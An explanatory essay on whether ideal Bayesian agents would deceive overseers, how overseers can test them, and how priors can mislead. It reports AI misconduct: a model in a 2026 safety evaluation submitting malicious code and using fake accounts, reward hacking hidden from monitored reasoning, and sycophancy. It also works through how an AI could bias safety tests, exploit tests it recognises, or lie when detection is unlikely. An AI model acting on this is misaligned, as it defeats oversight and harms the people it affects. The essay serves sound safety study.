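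To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob's latent variable is the full record of the first hundred presses. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already has the record learns nothing from *X*₁. Alice's concept must therefore be recoverable from *X*₁ alone and, by the same argument with the second batch, from *X*₂ alone.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, where 1 bit is complete uncertainty between two equally likely answers. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same result. Temperature is another example,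 since any moderately large part of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature of the whole.

This is a good reason to expect two ideal reasoners to share some concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell add that today's neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. But natural latent variables don't always exist, and the agents also have to agree on how to divide up their observations. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't find it. Wentworth and Lorell say agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

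The theorem also doesn't show that people's values depend only on natural latent variables. Someone may care about the happiness of a stranger who left no trace, even though that happiness fails the redundancy condition because no observation reveals it. Agents can also share concepts without sharing goals, as the two button agents with opposite payoffs do.

A reasoner may also share all of our concepts without knowing which one we meant. An agent that learns about neutrons can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons. Both count under Yudkowsky's definition of diamond, but programmers who knew only about atoms would have had no reason to specify that. Arbital's article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Two reasoners could agree about every part of a chimpanzee's brain and what each part does, and still have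 to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee.

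## Would an ideal agent deceive, and could it deceive an ideal overseer?

An AI can understand exactly what its overseer is asking and still have a reason to answer falsely. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. Under the formal definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another about a statement if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second has a false belief about the statement, and the first doesn't share that belief. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. For example, a weak army might hold its position so that the enemy will think it is strong and stay away.

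*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception more loosely, as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This avoids having to decide whether a language model believes or intends anything. An ideal Bayesian agent has beliefs and a goal by definition, so the stricter definition works well here, and it also excludes honest mistakes, such as an AI passing on a false belief of its own.

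### Why better reasoning leaves the motive in place

The button agent with the mistyped payoff has just watched the stranger succeed, and it expects to gain 1/3 by pressing. Its builder, who wants nobody to touch the button, asks whether it plans to press. If it answers truthfully, she corrects the payoff and it gains nothing. If it says no and she believes it, it can press. Suppose that she sees through the lie with probability *d*, and that the agent then loses 1 by its own standard. Lying is worth

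$$(1-d)\times\tfrac{1}{3} - d \times 1 = \frac{1-4d}{3}$$

so the agent lies if *d* is below 1/4.

The agent has a motive to deceive because its goal conflicts with the builder's and it knows something she doesn't. Lying would be pointless if she could read the agent's plans directly, and the truth would serve the agent just as well if she also wanted the button pressed. Better reasoning gives the agent a more accurate estimate of *d* and probably helps it lie more convincingly, but it doesn't make the goals agree. A bounded agent may be honest only because it can't keep a false story consistent, but an ideal agent has no such difficulty.

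*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, concludes that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when circumstances prompt them to. This holds for an ideal agent only if it expects to gain more from deceiving than it loses. Designers can increase the expected loss by making honesty part of the goal, as Nayebi does by ranking truth-telling above the task. An ideal agent with such a goal tells the truth to the extent that the designers have defined truth correctly.

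An agent that shares its overseer's goal can still have a motive to deceive. The robot that was 99% sure of its action scored 0.4 higher, measured by what the human wants, when it acted at once than when it deferred to a human who errs 5% of the time. If it needed her permission and could be sure of getting it by exaggerating the evidence, exaggerating would gain her that 0.4 on average. This motive disappears if the human is also ideal and shares the robot's prior, because she would then draw the same conclusion as the robot from the unexaggerated evidence.

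### Persuading an ideal judge

If the overseer is an ideal Bayesian, her expected posterior equals her prior. The same identity stops a value learner from steering its beliefs towards an easier goal. It holds because the chance that a hypothesis is true and a particular message arrives, summed over all possible messages, is the chance that the hypothesis is true. If one message would make her more confident, another must make her less confident, and the two effects balance when weighted by the messages' probabilities. So by her own probabilities, nobody can mislead her on average. But she needs the right probabilities for how the AI chooses what to show her, as the overseer had when she knew that the AI had picked one success out of ten presses.

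The identity still allows a lot of influence, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two possible errors equally bad. The prosecutor and judge both start with a 0.3 probability of guilt. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows this as well as the prosecutor's goal and choice of investigation.

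The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. Out of every 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent.

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
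|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

After a result that points to guilt, the judge's posterior is 30/60, or 0.5. She is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers. (He could make her strictly prefer to convict by clearing slightly more innocent people.) After the other result, her posterior is 0. Her average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which satisfies the identity. Yet she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

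The prosecutor benefits because the judge's decision changes only when her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. Making her 99% sure would gain him no more convictions than making her 50% sure, so he groups the guilty defendants with as many innocent ones as he can while keeping her belief at 50%. In general, if she convicts only at a posterior of *t* or more and her prior is lower than *t*, the highest possible conviction rate is the prior divided by *t*, which here is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If she required 0.9, the highest rate would be 1/3, slightly more than the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

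The judge makes the right decision in 70% of cases, the same as if she had heard nothing and acquitted everyone. The investigation doesn't harm her, but only the prosecutor benefits from it. He hasn't deceived her, since she knows that half of the people she convicts are guilty.

A laboratory could face a similar situation if it let an AI assistant design the safety test for a new model. Suppose the laboratory starts out 90% sure that the model is aligned and releases it only if it becomes at least 95% sure. With a perfect test, it would release the model 90% of the time. An assistant trying to get the model released could raise this to 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%, with a test that every aligned model and nearly half of misaligned ones pass. The laboratory would know that one in twenty of the models it released this way was misaligned. Tadepalli, in *bayesian persuasion*, also applies the theory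 to persuasive AI, but expects that in most practical cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world, as the theory requires.

The prosecutor can't hide or change a result once he has it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this rule. In its example, a central bank publishes either an honest report or whatever the country's leader wants, and a firm reading the report can't tell which. Suppose, similarly, that the prosecutor secretly gets to write the result himself in 20% of cases, and always writes "guilty". An ideal judge discounts "guilty" results because they may be fake, but the prosecutor can still reach a conviction rate of 60% if his genuine investigations clear 5/7 of innocent defendants instead of 4/7. If he writes more than 3/7 of the results himself, the judge never convicts, because even if his genuine investigations were perfect, a result of "guilty" would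 leave innocence more likely than guilt.

### What talk can convey

Often an AI makes a claim about itself with no investigation behind it. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse such messages between a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. In every equilibrium of their model, meaning that each party does the best it can given what the other does, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

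Suppose the right amount of autonomy for an AI on some task is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The AI knows the number and the overseer doesn't. She wants to grant exactly that amount, while the AI wants 0.1 more, and each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the amount granted and the amount they want. If she believed any exact figure the AI reported, it would report 0.1 more than the truth. An ideal overseer would expect this and subtract 0.1, which would give the AI a reason to add even more, so no exact figure can be credible.

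The overseer can trust a vague message. Suppose the AI says "low" if the number is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The overseer grants the average of the range it is told, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the number is exactly 0.3, the AI would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so either message suits it equally. Below 0.3 it prefers the smaller grant and above 0.3 it prefers the larger one, so it has no reason to lie.

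The number of possible ranges depends on how much the two parties' wishes differ. If the AI wanted only 0.01 more than the overseer, its messages could distinguish up to seven ranges. If it wanted 0.25 more, they could convey nothing. The AI's bias doesn't gain it any autonomy on average, because the average grant is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, the same as the average of the right amounts. Both parties would be better off if the AI could prove its exact number.

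Crawford and Sobel find that the receiver generally does better the closer its preferences are to the sender's. But Kamenica and Gentzkow find that when the sender designs an investigation, closer preferences can reduce how much information the sender conveys.

A misaligned model that wants its overseer to trust it whatever the truth is will say yes when asked whether it is aligned. An aligned model will also say yes, so the answer gives the overseer no evidence. An overseer who assigned a 10% probability to misalignment before asking still assigns 10% afterward.

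### Testing a model that may be misaligned

Tests can provide more information than talk, but only if misaligned models sometimes behave differently from aligned ones. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that aligned models pass every test. A misaligned model slips with probability *s* in each test, independently of the others. After *n* clean tests,

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid n \text{ clean tests}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-s)^n}{0.1\,(1-s)^n + 0.9}$$

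| Chance of a slip in each test | Probability of misalignment after 20 clean tests | Clean tests needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% | 47 |
| 0.5% | 9.1% | 479 |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

If both kinds of model behave identically in tests, a clean result has a likelihood of 1 under either hypothesis, so the probability stays at 10%. More capable models presumably slip less often, so the same clean record becomes less reassuring as models improve.

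The calculation is also too optimistic if the slips aren't independent. Suppose half of misaligned models slip in 10% of tests and the other half never slip. The average slip rate is still 5%, but 20 clean tests lower the probability of misalignment only to about 5.9%, and no number of tests can bring it below about 5.3%.

An ideal agent never slips by accident, but it will misbehave in a test if it thinks the opportunity is probably real. Suppose it gains 1 by misbehaving in a real situation and loses 4 by misbehaving in a test. If it can't tell the two apart and assigns probability *t* to being in a test, it misbehaves when 1 − *t* is greater than 4*t*, which means *t* is below 0.2. It then misbehaves in both settings, so it is caught when tested. If *t* is above 0.2, it behaves well in both.

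A test that looks exactly like a real situation shows how the agent will act in that situation. It doesn't settle whether the agent is aligned, and the agent might act differently where it has far more to gain. The test also stops predicting real behaviour if the agent can recognise it as a test. An ideal agent would use every available clue to do so, but it can't distinguish two situations that give it identical observations.

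Nobody can mislead an ideal overseer on average, but that average is calculated with her own probabilities. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove that, roughly, when two agents have different priors, each expects better evidence to bring the other's beliefs closer to his own prior. Suppose an overseer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and she gives it a test in which a misaligned model has a 5% chance of revealing itself and an aligned model always passes. She expects her probability of misalignment to remain 10% on average. A model that knows it is misaligned expects the test to raise her probability to about 14% on average, while an aligned model knows it will fall to about 9.5%. The misaligned model would therefore rather avoid the test, and an ideal overseer would treat reluctance as evidence of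 misalignment.

A bounded overseer can confidently reach a false conclusion. Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that a model is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned model would fail half of her tests when it would actually pass them all. After 20 clean tests, she puts the probability of misalignment at about one in nine million, although it should still be 10%. An overseer with unlimited computation would make the same error if her prior left out models that behave well only in tests. An overseer who is ideal in the relevant sense has to include that hypothesis.

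### When the written reasoning stops being evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of misbehaviour. This reasoning is better evidence than the answers as long as the model isn't shaping it for the overseer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

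During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

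Suppose that one solution in five is a hack and that the model never mentions hacking in an honest solution. A solution that doesn't mention hacking would then have a 2.7% chance of being a hack at the start of training and an 8.3% chance by the end. An ideal overseer who knew both rates would adjust for this, but an overseer who only counted suspicious words would conclude that hacking had fallen sharply when it had probably risen.

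The Google run shows that punishing the evidence of a problem can make the evidence less reliable without reducing the problem. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The run doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone, because training that penalises certain words will favour solutions without those words, whether or not the model has any beliefs about who reads what it writes.

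### Tests that models recognise

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of AI models when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a software project that was not part of the test. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

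*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a hacking challenge with a specified target, and the study measured whether the model would attack outsiders instead. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

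Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the runs whose reasoning the researchers analysed. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never, suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether these models are better aligned or just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

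In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real, so the 32% could overstate the danger.

The researchers also recreated the original incident in simulation to compare what models say with what they do. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm, although for three of them this gap between answers and actions mostly vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The gap need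 not be deception, since alignment training may affect answers to questions more than behaviour during long tasks. But a correct answer about harm still gives an overseer only weak evidence of how the model will act.

Mythos 5 also often argued that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human developers commonly keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue. An ideal Bayesian agent couldn't drift towards a convenient belief in this way, because its expected posterior equals its prior. It could still give an overseer the same arguments without believing them.

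Opus 5.5's clean record covers 300 runs. If a misaligned model would attack in 5% of such runs, independently each time, the record would lower a 10% probability of misalignment to less than one in ten million. The probability would stay at 10%, however, if a misaligned model would recognise every run as a test and behave well. An aligned model can also recognise a test, so doing so isn't itself a sign of misalignment, but it makes these two cases much harder to tell apart.

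## Can an ideal agent's prior lead it badly astray?

An ideal overseer can be badly wrong about a model if her prior leaves out the right hypothesis, and the same is true of an ideal AI. The usual reply, that a prior matters less as evidence comes in, is largely true for prediction but much less so for action.

### What enough evidence can fix

Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of symbols one at a time. Each of its hypotheses predicts every symbol with certainty, and the true one has a prior weight of *w*. Count a mistake whenever the agent gave the symbol that appears a probability of 1/2 or less. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 and never falls below *w*, because no evidence contradicts the true hypothesis. Therefore

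$$\text{number of mistakes} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

If the true hypothesis is a program with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence. With the universal prior, a program's weight depends on its length, which depends on the language in which the programs are written. But Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the language changes the number of mistakes only by a constant.

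The limit depends on realizability. If *w* is 0, the formula gives infinity, and the agent may keep making mistakes forever, as it does with the 0.62 button. Realizability is even harder to achieve for an agent inside its own world, which is one of the difficulties behind *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The formula also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how much harm they do. The last of the 100 could come after a million correct predictions, at the moment when a mistake does the most harm.

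### Why acting is harder than predicting

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, unlike a weather forecaster, who sees the weather whatever she predicted. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI therefore learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

Suppose the button agent cares only about the present press. It expects to lose 0.2 by pressing, so it declines and learns nothing. If the true success rate is 0.8, it gives up 1.4 each time, forever, even though the true rate is among its hypotheses. A more patient agent would experiment, but Leike and Hutter say that no universal prior makes AIXI explore enough, so it can keep its prior's bias indefinitely.

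Designers could make the agent explore more, but some experiments are irreversible. For example, an agent might have a lever that it can pull only once, and earn 0.5 per step if it leaves the lever alone. In one possible world, pulling it earns 1 per step for ever, and in another it earns 0 for ever. The agent would do best to pull the lever in the first world but not in the second. Nothing it can observe beforehand distinguishes the two, so no agent, however intelligent, can do best in both.

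The ideal agent pulls the lever if it gives the first world a probability above 1/2. That is the right choice by its own prior, but if the prior is wrong, the agent finds out too late. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* points out that exploring enough to guarantee the best long-run behaviour requires catastrophic mistakes in some environments. People avoid many such traps because pain and disgust keep them away from sharp objects and rotten food. An AI may have a similar bias towards its own survival, but that bias wouldn't keep it from disabling the people who could correct it, since the trap there is for the people.

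### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI treat almost every experiment as a trap. They take any computable policy, however poor, and define a punishing environment for it. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior would predict. If the agent ever departs from the policy, its reward is 0 forever. The *dogmatic prior* gives the punishing environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary universal prior weight ε/2. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so realizability holds whenever the true environment is computable.

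Take ε = 0.01, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. After rescaling, the agent gives the punishing world a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%. Suppose the policy earns 0.1 per step and the agent could really earn 1 by doing something else. Even if it is sure of earning 1 outside the punishing world, departing looks worth only

$$\frac{1}{1.01}\times 0 + \frac{0.01}{1.01}\times 1 \approx 0.0099$$

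The agent therefore keeps to the policy. After a million steps, it still assigns about 99% probability to the punishing world, because both hypotheses have predicted every observation equally well. A single departure from the policy would show which hypothesis is true, but the agent expects that departing would forfeit nearly all future reward. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't reduce reward. The agent departs only if the policy's expected future reward falls to about 0.01 or less.

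This works for any computable policy, including one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter also prove that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the best one under some universal prior.

Designers would be unlikely to choose a dogmatic prior by accident. If the prior gave equal weight to a mirror-image world in which any departure earned full reward forever, the agent would estimate the value of departing at about 0.5 and would try it. But nobody has found a natural choice of programming language that would settle which prior is reasonable.

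### Could the universal prior be malign?

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that even an ordinary universal prior might mislead whoever uses it, and might do so on purpose. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail:

1. The universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have a large weight.
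2. Some simple universes produce intelligent life. Xu guesses that describing one takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by a few simple rules.
3. The inhabitants may discover that their universe is simple. They can then infer that it has some weight in the universal priors that people or machines use elsewhere.
4. A program that simulates their universe must also read its output from somewhere in it. The inhabitants guess where, and write there an accurate prediction of what some important decision-maker in another universe will observe.
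5. At a crucial moment, they write a false prediction that leads the decision-maker to do what they want.

The honest hypothesis must describe our universe and also specify one camera in it, and specifying the camera takes many bits. The malign program doesn't contain those bits. Its inhabitants instead find the camera by looking for places where someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision.

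If the honest program is 1,000 bits long and the malign one is 990, the malign program starts with 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as much weight. Both predict every observation correctly until the inhabitants intervene, so the ratio doesn't change before then. If these were the only two hypotheses, the agent would be 99.9% sure of the false prediction. If the malign program were 1,010 bits long, the agent would give it a probability of only 0.1%. The argument therefore depends on a difference in length that nobody knows how to calculate.

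The limit on mistakes still holds. The malign program loses all its weight after one false prediction, but that prediction may cause lasting harm if the agent relies on it to make an irreversible decision.

Critics have objected to almost every step of this argument. One objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the program contains no instruction to turn malign, because the change follows from the inhabitants' plan, which follows from the simple laws of their universe. Another is that civilisations with different goals would cancel out one another's influence. Xu answers that the simplest civilisation may dominate, because the prior favours short programs so heavily. The civilisations could also take turns, for example by having each of a hundred act with a probability of 1%.

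Michael Cohen makes a stronger objection in an exchange with Christiano on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants can study the laws of their universe, but they can't learn from any observation where the program reads its output. Cohen's example has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, which gives 3⁸⁰ combinations, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants guess the right one. Christiano answers that they can ignore the combinations they have no way of influencing and write the same message in many places at once. He thinks a civilisation that is trying to be read is far more likely to succeed than a camera that nobody built for that purpose, though neither he nor Cohen can reliably estimate how much more likely.

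In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) argues that the universal prior has a flaw that simulators could exploit. He used to reject Christiano's argument altogether, because he thought that if the universal prior gave simulators significant probability, so should we. But we know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, and probably runs on a brain or a computer. The universal prior doesn't include this knowledge, so it assigns a low probability to its observations coming from a robot rather than from the inside of a star. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain why the observations come from a robot.

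Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". For the prior to be malign, the other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power for a great many simulations. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit, and the predictor must be able to work out what they want. He also thinks crucial moments become rarer over time, so a predictor that keeps seeing no intervention should eventually conclude that none will come, though this could take many years. His guess seems reasonable, but he supports it with a list of obstacles rather than a proof.

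### One strange prior, or every powerful predictor?

If the trouble came only from ignoring running time, designers could address it by also penalising slow programs. Xu thinks this might help, because a civilisation takes a very long time to evolve and study other universes. But a fast program can still search for and run a malign program. Xu also suggests choosing the prior's programming language based on some unpredictable historical detail, so that outsiders wouldn't know which predictor to target.

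A reviewer of Xu's essay argues that the problem is much more general, arising for any agent that prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well enough to work out what simulators would do. Any powerful AI needs the simplicity preference and the reasoning ability, so the reviewer would change the hypotheses by having the AI reason about the world as a whole and not only about its own inputs. A commenter replies that no abstract argument about simulators would persuade him to stab his family, and that designers could make an AI stop and ask when its motives conflict. The reviewer doubts that this would work if the malign hypotheses had astronomically more weight than the others.

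For the worry to apply to a practical predictor, the predictor must also be able to reason about the simulators. One participant in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* says the argument requires a gap between the power needed to use a prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. Another replies that such gaps are common, because almost every problem has both efficient and inefficient solutions. That makes the worry possible for other predictors, but not likely for any particular one. Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests that a malign hypothesis about the source of reward could make AIXI behave much like an inner-misaligned system.

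### Acting well on a wrong model

A missing hypothesis can cause trouble even without simulators. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, an idea from economics. An agent acts, then adopts whichever of its hypotheses best fits the results. It is in equilibrium if its action is still the best one under that hypothesis. The hypothesis can be false, because the agent may never consider a better one.

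The first example is *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with users even when they are wrong. Suppose users approve of 60% of sycophantic answers and 80% of honest ones. The agent wrongly assumes that the two rates must add to 100%, as if sycophancy and honesty were opposite ends of one scale.

| What the agent has always done | Approval it expects for agreeing | Approval it expects for honesty | What it does next |
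|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 60% | 40% | Agrees |
| Answered honestly | 20% | 80% | Answers honestly |

Once the agent has a habit of honesty or sycophancy, that habit reinforces itself, even though honesty earns more approval. An agent with a mixed record keeps agreeing with users if more than 75% of its past answers were sycophantic. If both approval rates are below 50%, each habit makes the other look better, so the agent switches back and forth. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if users approve of more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of sycophantic ones.

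The paper compares this agent with one that already knows both approval rates and so always picks the better answer. But an agent with the right hypotheses could also keep agreeing if it had never tried answering honestly, like the button agent that never presses. The comparison leaves out this possibility, which makes the wrong model look responsible for the whole problem.

Xu and colleagues then tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each model repeatedly chose between agreeing with a user's factual error and correcting it, and could see its ten most recent results. They tried 100 combinations of approval rates for the two responses. Where the theory predicted honesty or sycophancy, the models mostly behaved as predicted. When both rates were high, the outcome varied widely between runs, and when both were low, the models switched most often. These results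 fit the theory, but they don't show that the models made the assumed mistake. A model that repeated an answer after approval and changed it after disapproval could produce a similar pattern.

The second example is deception. Honesty earns 10, successful deception earns 100 and getting caught costs 100. Deception is worth more than honesty only if the chance of getting caught is below

$$\frac{100-10}{100-(-100)} = 0.45$$

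An overconfident agent's prior gives zero probability to any risk above 10%. If the real risk is 90%, its estimate still can't rise above 10%, whatever the evidence. It expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 from each deception but loses 80 on average. A pessimistic agent whose prior gives zero probability to any risk below 90% always stays honest. An agent whose prior includes risks both above and below 45% may deceive or stay honest, because it learns nothing about the risk while it stays honest.

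In the experiment, models in the overconfident condition chose deception almost every time, even as the real risk approached 100%. Models in the pessimistic condition almost never did, even when the risk was zero. The overconfidence and pessimism came from beliefs described in the models' instructions, so the experiment shows that such instructions can outweigh contrary results. It doesn't show what beliefs ordinary training produces.

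Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should design an agent's beliefs so that no unsafe action could seem justified, and that changing rewards is not enough. But rewards matter more in their own formula than this conclusion suggests. If the agent knew that the penalty for getting caught was 1,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.08, and the overconfident agent would stop deceiving once the evidence had raised its estimate to 10%. Designing the beliefs also has a drawback, since the pessimistic agent avoids the feared action even when it is harmless and useful.

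### An agent that assumes the worst

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter use pessimism more selectively in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent has an ordinary prior and updates it exactly. To choose an action, it collects its most probable hypotheses until their total probability reaches a threshold β, then picks the plan whose worst result across those hypotheses is best. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that the designers already trust.

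Suppose the agent believes that pulling the lever has a 95% chance of giving a reward of 1 forever and a 5% chance of causing permanent ruin. An ideal agent expects 0.95 from pulling it and 0.5 from leaving it alone, so it pulls. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.99 has to consider the ruinous world, where pulling is worth 0, so it leaves the lever alone. With β = 0.9, it would ignore that world and pull.

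Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers like, avoid causing any event of a chosen kind that has never happened before. The designers don't have to tell the agent which kinds of event worry them. The mechanism is similar to that of the dogmatic prior. For each model of the world, the agent also considers a version in which the new event leads to zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two until the event happens. If the second version takes ten more bits to describe, it keeps about a thousandth of the first one's weight, so the agent takes it into account if its pessimism parameter β is above roughly 0.999.

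The agent learns about unfamiliar actions by watching the mentor. Over time, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero.

This kind of safety has serious drawbacks. The theorem guarantees that the agent will match the mentor, but not that it will do better, and an agent that avoids everything unprecedented will also avoid new cures. If the mentor has already done something harmful, the agent no longer has a reason to treat it as new. The guarantees also require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses, and the calculation is far beyond any real computer. *The hard core of alignment* counts designs of this kind among the more hopeful ones, but objects that people manage to grow up to be kind without deferring to others all their lives.

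### An oracle that estimates harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, 2024) separates the agent that chooses actions from an oracle, a system that only answers questions. When the agent proposes an action, the oracle estimates the chance of harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

An average risk estimate can be misleading. Suppose the oracle assigns 99% probability to a hypothesis under which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 1% to a hypothesis under which the chance is 50%. The average is about 0.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action, even though the real risk is 50% if the second hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for cautious but plausible hypotheses and use the highest risk estimate among them.

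The guardrail has to know how improbable a hypothesis must be before it is safe to ignore. Evidence can count against the truth for a while by bad luck, but a Bayesian can limit how far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis *h*\* never falls below a fixed fraction of its prior:

$$P(h^* \mid \text{data}) \;\ge\; \delta \times P(h^*)$$

If the truth has a prior of one in a thousand and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, the guardrail must check each action against every hypothesis with a posterior of at least one in 100,000. Any one of them can block the action. Many harmless actions will therefore fail the test, especially before the oracle has much data.

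This approach gives some protection against a malign hypothesis. The guardrail follows the highest estimate of harm, so a hypothesis that falsely predicts safety can't override a true one that predicts harm. The most a malign hypothesis could do is block useful actions by predicting harm that wouldn't happen. But the protection fails if the true hypothesis has no weight, or less than the designers assumed. The designers also have to define harm, and a practical system has to search an enormous number of hypotheses without missing the ones that predict harm.

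These bounds are part of the theory behind Bengio's *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. *The hard core of alignment* agrees that a system trained to predict is less likely to interfere with its own training, but considers it much less useful than an agent. To get things done, developers would still have to connect it to a system that acts, and the guardrail would then protect people only from the harms its designers defined.

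## Can an agent that is part of the world be an ideal Bayesian?

Many of the guarantees in the previous section hold only if the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but they don't include any world that contains another agent like AIXI, or anything else that depends on how AIXI reasons.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

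A simple relative of AIXI has the universal prior and only guesses the next symbol, 0 or 1, in a fixed sequence. It always guesses the symbol it considers more likely. If a program could work out these guesses, someone could write a slightly longer program, say 1,000 bits in all, that works out each guess and prints the other symbol. That program would be one of the agent's hypotheses, with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so by the limit in the previous section the agent would make at most 1,000 mistakes on its output. But the agent would guess wrongly at every step, which is a contradiction, so no program can work out the guesses.

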